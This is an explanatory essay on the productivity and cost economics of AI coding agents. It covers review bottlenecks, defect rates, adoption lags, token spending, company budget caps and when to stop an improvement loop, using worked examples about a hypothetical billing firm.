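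Some open-source projects hardly review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI got no review or comment from anyone but the submitter. Developers with little previous involvement in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did.

A strict version of the bottleneck argument can't be right, at least at Anthropic, where code per person rose eightfold. Kwa points out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then faster coding could at most double the amount of code, because researchers would run out of time for the other work. Kwa infers that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work at Anthropic is at least 0.5, twice the figure Demirer and colleagues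 got for developers on GitHub.

The two estimates concern different kinds of work, so both could be correct. Much of the extra code could also be unnecessarily long or barely useful. According to Kwa, developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code on tasks where they could use AI.

### Does twice as much code mean twice as many bugs?

A common argument against faster coding starts from a simple product:

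$$\text{new defects} = \text{changes} \times \text{defects per change}.$$

If the billing firm merges 100 changes a month and 5% of them contain a bug, it adds five bugs a month. If it merges 200 changes of the same quality, it adds ten. To avoid adding more bugs than before, it would have to halve the defect rate.

The best test of this argument comes from reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is reassuring about the quality of each change. But reverts per developer still rose to about 1.4 times the old level, because all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times the old level.

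Faster coding did bring more faults, but the increase was smaller than predicted. Reverts rose by 40%, whereas they would have risen by 80% if the defect rate had stayed constant. Reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth, even though the typical pull request got larger.

Reverts undercount bugs, though, because developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The number of bug-fixing pull requests rose to 2.6 times its old level, faster than pull requests in general. AI may have made it easier to fix old bugs that nobody had had time for, or the new code may have needed more fixing. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't have the company's bug reports. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, which is weak evidence for the first explanation.

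Other data look much worse. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, has data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes its 2026 findings that bugs per developer rose by 54%, incidents (such as outages) per pull request by 243%, and time in review by 441%, while merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16%. Taken at face value, these figures mean each change became more likely to cause problems, so anyone relying on the simple argument would have underestimated the damage.

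Faros AI also reports that developers completed 66% more large projects each, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's finding of no clear increase. Changes in its customers' data aren't necessarily effects of AI, and the company benefits if managers worry about what they aren't measuring. But its results are in the same direction as those of DORA, a research program on how well organizations deliver software. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarizes DORA's finding as more throughput, "but often at the cost of stability".

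A company that merges much more code with AI's help is likely to have more bugs in total. It is still unclear whether each change is more likely to contain a bug, and that probably depends on how carefully the company checks its code. A company with more bugs may still spend less time fixing them. If the billing firm has 40% more bugs but AI halves the time each takes to fix, its programmers spend 30% less time fixing bugs, though its customers may still get more wrong bills before anyone notices.

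### Are organizations just slow to adapt?

People who expect larger gains reply that companies take time to reorganize around a new technology. He et al. compare their results with firms' large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had also changed how they worked and trained their staff. At the company they studied, output barely changed when the company announced its target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the company reached its target only in the tenth month.

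Productivity can fall before it rises. Using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a "J-curve" in American factories, where AI hurt productivity and profits in the short run and brought gains later. The early losses were concentrated among older businesses. That resembles the weak results in older repositories, although factory AI before 2021 had little in common with today's coding agents.

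Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggests other reasons why faster coding hasn't yet led to more finished features. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or technical debt, and many companies use AI mainly for low-risk work such as fixing old bugs. Both could change as companies gain confidence. Jellyfish sells tools for managing this kind of transition, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the gains are still to come.

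The evidence that time alone brings gains is weak. In He and colleagues' data, the average developer's output was 1.32 times its old level three months after adopting AI, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. Output varied far more with how much developers used AI than with how long they had used it. Those in the top quarter for usage produced about three times as much from the first month, while light users gained nothing. Heavy users may also have differed from light users in other ways.

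Better models may matter more than adaptation. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits was fairly stable for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In a study of one company, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after new models came out, but so few people there still worked without AI that the comparison was imprecise. A better model could also ease the review bottleneck if its code needed less checking.

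Anthropic may already have adapted to faster coding. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment of the company found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But METR judged progress there mainly by how well new models did on well-specified tasks. A firm that sells billing software needs customers, accountants and perhaps regulators to accept its changes, and faster coding does little to speed up their decisions.

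If slow adaptation is the main problem, the firms that adopted agents first should start completing more features than similar firms that adopted later, even if both use the same models. If review and decisions are a lasting limit, the early adopters should produce more code but not many more features. It may be too early to tell, because Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, only about a year after Claude Code came out.

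## What does repeated improvement cost, and when does it stop paying?

He et al. found that the company that doubled its pull requests also increased its spending on Claude Code, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over those months, so the AI cost per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19.

But developers' time costs far more than that. If a developer costs the company $16,000 a month, or about $100 an hour, the combined cost of developer and AI fell from about $616 per pull request to $380. That is a real saving only if AI caused the increase in pull requests and the extra ones were worth having.

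### The cost of an accepted change

An improvement loop has four main costs: model use, computing time for tests, human review, and the later cost of faults that get past the checker. The firm pays the first three for every attempt, including the ones it rejects. Write $m$, $t$ and $r$ for those costs per attempt, $a$ for the share of attempts accepted, $d$ for the share of accepted changes that turn out to be faulty, and $D$ for the average cost of a fault. Then

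$$\text{cost per accepted change} = \frac{m + t + r}{a} + dD.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt costs the billing firm $3 in model use and $25 in review (15 minutes at $100 an hour). The tests cost almost nothing, and the reviewer accepts 30% of attempts. Then 100 attempts cost $2,800 and produce 30 accepted changes, or about $93 per accepted change, not counting the cost of later faults.

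| What changes | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $93 |
| Model use becomes free | $83 |
| The reviewer accepts 60% of attempts | $47 |
| Review takes five minutes | $38 |
| A $2 AI review removes half the bad attempts before a person sees them | $71 |
| The $2 AI review replaces the person and accepts the same share | $17 |

Making model use free would save only about $10 per accepted change, because most of the money goes on reviewing attempts that the firm rejects. A more expensive model can therefore lower the total cost per accepted change if more of its attempts are accepted. If paying $9 per attempt instead of $3 raises the acceptance rate to 40%, an accepted change costs $85.

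Replacing the human reviewer saves the most, about $77 per accepted change, but it may let more faults through. If a fault costs $1,000 to find and repair, the saving disappears once the share of faulty changes rises by 7.7 percentage points. A fault in an internal chart might cost almost nothing, while one that sends wrong bills to thousands of customers could cost far more than $1,000.

AI review can also use many tokens, and providers charge by the token. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which code review took 59.4% of the tokens that a team of agents used. Some costs appear only after the code is running. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) describes a study of 3.52 million changes in which AI-generated code led to 5–8% higher growth in computing and memory use. The AI-generated code also drew 1.92 times as many review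 discussions that blocked a change.

Computing makes up a larger share of the cost when no person reviews each attempt. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating one program, which would cost about $200 at $2 an hour. Cheaper computing would therefore reduce AlphaEvolve's costs far more than the billing firm's.

### Why long runs use so many tokens

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send it the history of the task again at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens to the history, the total input over $n$ steps is

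$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

With 2,000 new tokens per step, a 10-step run sends 110,000 tokens and a 50-step run sends 2.55 million, which is 23 times as many tokens for five times as many steps.

Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means they store the work of processing earlier text and charge less to reuse it. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, rereading the 2.45 million tokens of history in the 50-step run costs as much as 245,000 new tokens. That is still more than the cost of the run's 100,000 new tokens.

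*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest cost at every stage of fixing a problem. Across eight models, a problem from SWE-bench Verified took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Using several agents takes even more tokens, since each keeps its own history. Anthropic estimates that teams of Claude Code agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents plan before they act.

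Long runs often waste tokens. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the second-cheapest run succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the two most expensive runs did little or no better. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Agents also spent more on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, perhaps because they couldn't detect when to stop. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. Limiting the spending on each attempt is therefore an easy way to save money.

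Budgeting for a task in advance is harder. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use, the estimates were usually too low and correlated only weakly with the real totals (0.39 at best). *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), however, reports that a cheap trial can predict a new task's cost, and that more careful instructions substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

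### Budgets, caps and prices in 2026

Many companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible at the start of 2026, but were limiting its use by the summer. Uber ranked its engineers by their AI use and spent its annual AI budget in the first few months (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool (PYMNTS, *Uber Caps AI Coding Costs After Exhausting Annual Budget*, citing Bloomberg).

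Meta and AT&T also capped employees' AI use, and Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked employees by how much AI they used (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026; Landymore, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, 2026). In August, Moore (*'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*, 2026) reported that Microsoft had introduced limits too.

GitHub also changed its pricing on June 1, when it began charging for Copilot by token use. Until then, a quick question and an agent session lasting hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub had been paying much of the difference and called the old system "no longer sustainable". The business plan still costs $19 per user per month, but that now buys $19 worth of AI use, and companies can pay for more. Some of the rise in companies' bills may therefore come from the end of subsidies, even where developers work as before.

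Typical spending is still far below Uber's cap. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a guide to Claude Code, gave an average of $50–60 per developer per month in mid-2025. The company's 2026 figure is $150–250.

### Falling prices and rising use

The price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, according to a Silicon Data index that Rogelberg cites, yet spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Rogelberg also cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large.

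Epoch AI argues that the cost of running models may not remain a burden, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. This is a good argument for a firm that wants the same work done next year. The billing firm could then give its routine fixes to a cheaper model that matches today's best. But so far companies have mostly used cheaper tokens to do more, with longer runs and better models, and rising use has outweighed falling prices. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

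Uber may be an exception. Its chief technology officer said in August that better caching and more efficient default models had reduced its cost per token, even though four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools. He didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing power overall.

A company that spends more on AI may be getting more work for the money, but companies have had trouble finding out whether they are. In May, Uber's chief operating officer said it was very hard to connect the company's AI use with more useful features for customers.

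### Gartner's forecast

In June, the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 "AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary", mainly because token use is rising and pricing is moving from a fixed price per user to charging by use. Gartner also expects AI companies to raise prices to pay for their infrastructure and become profitable, and expects light users to use the tools more.

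Gartner's announcement gives no calculation, salary figure, or country. The company also sells advice on controlling these costs, so it benefits if managers worry about them. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that running a trillion-parameter model would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. The two forecasts could both be right only if companies use far more tokens, move to more expensive models, or find that providers pass on little of the savings.

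A rough calculation suggests that the June forecast is too early for the average developer. Anthropic's average of $200 a month would have to rise about 50-fold to match a salary of $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. The average rose between three- and fourfold in roughly a year, and at that rate it would take about three more years, until 2029. Developers who also pay for other tools would reach that level sooner.

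Some companies are already close. Landymore cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing that the firms most committed to AI spend around $7,500 per employee per month, though not only on coding. At the company He and colleagues studied, another 12-fold rise would be enough, and spending there had just risen 20-fold in nine months. That growth is unlikely to continue for long, because it began when the company's developers were only starting to use Claude Code.

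Extrapolations like these also assume that companies will keep paying. Uber's cap allows $18,000 a year per tool, which is well below a developer's salary, and a company has little reason to spend more unless it gets more work in return. If an agent did the work of three developers, it could cost more than one salary and still be cheaper than employing all three.

### When to stop

Suppose the billing firm's staff run the revenue report 500 times a month, and their time costs $50 an hour. Cutting the wait from 40 seconds to nine saves about $215 a month, but cutting it by another second saves only about $7. Early rounds of a loop can fix costly faults like the slow report, but later rounds increasingly make small improvements to code that already works well.

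If $V$ is the expected value of the next accepted change, before subtracting the cost of any faults it introduces, another attempt is worthwhile only if

$$V > \frac{m + t + r}{a} + dD.$$

The firm should stop when the next accepted change is likely to be worth less than it costs. Suppose 5% of accepted changes cause a $1,000 fault. That adds an average of $50 to the original $93 cost of each accepted change, for a total of about $143. If the first accepted change is worth $1,000 and the value halves with every five further changes, the 15th is worth $144 and the 16th is worth $125, so the firm should stop after the 15th.

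Free model use would lower the cost to $133, which is still more than the 16th change is worth. If the firm used only the AI reviewer and its fault rate doubled to 10%, the cost would be $117, so the 16th change would pay but the 17th wouldn't. Cheaper attempts don't extend a loop by much when the value of each successive change falls this quickly.

The average value of a change can remain above its cost even after further changes stop paying for themselves. After 20 accepted changes in this example, the average change has been worth $362, well above its cost, but the 20th is worth only $72. According to Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, Claude Code's management tools now estimate the cost per commit. This estimate is useful for tracking a budget, but a manager deciding whether to pay for more commits needs to know what the next one will cost and what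 it will be worth.

An additional commit may cost much more than the average one. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. For example, if an engineer normally makes eight commits in a week with $200 of tokens, or $25 per commit, they would make only about 0.8 more in a week with $400 of tokens, or $250 per additional commit.

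The extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted. Engineers may use more tokens in weeks when the work is harder. In a company survey, most respondents in technical jobs also used agents for research, analysis or planning, which may never lead to a commit.

The other terms in the rule can also get worse. If the acceptance rate falls to 10% because the easy improvements have run out, an accepted change costs $330 in the example, including the cost of faults. A larger share of accepted changes will probably also be harmful, as in the earlier model of accepting and rejecting changes. Attempts may become more expensive as the program grows, as they did in SlopCodeBench. And if other changes are already waiting for review, each hour spent on the loop delays them and so costs more than $100.

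A firm can't know these numbers exactly, but it can watch for signs that they have changed. If the true acceptance rate were still 30%, ten rejections in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Ten attempts cost the billing firm $280, nearly all of it for review, so after ten straight rejections it should probably stop or choose a new goal. With AI review, ten attempts cost $50, so the firm can afford to keep trying longer. Continuing sometimes helps, as it did for Tian and colleagues' web-browsing agent, which made most of its progress through a single change in the tenth round.
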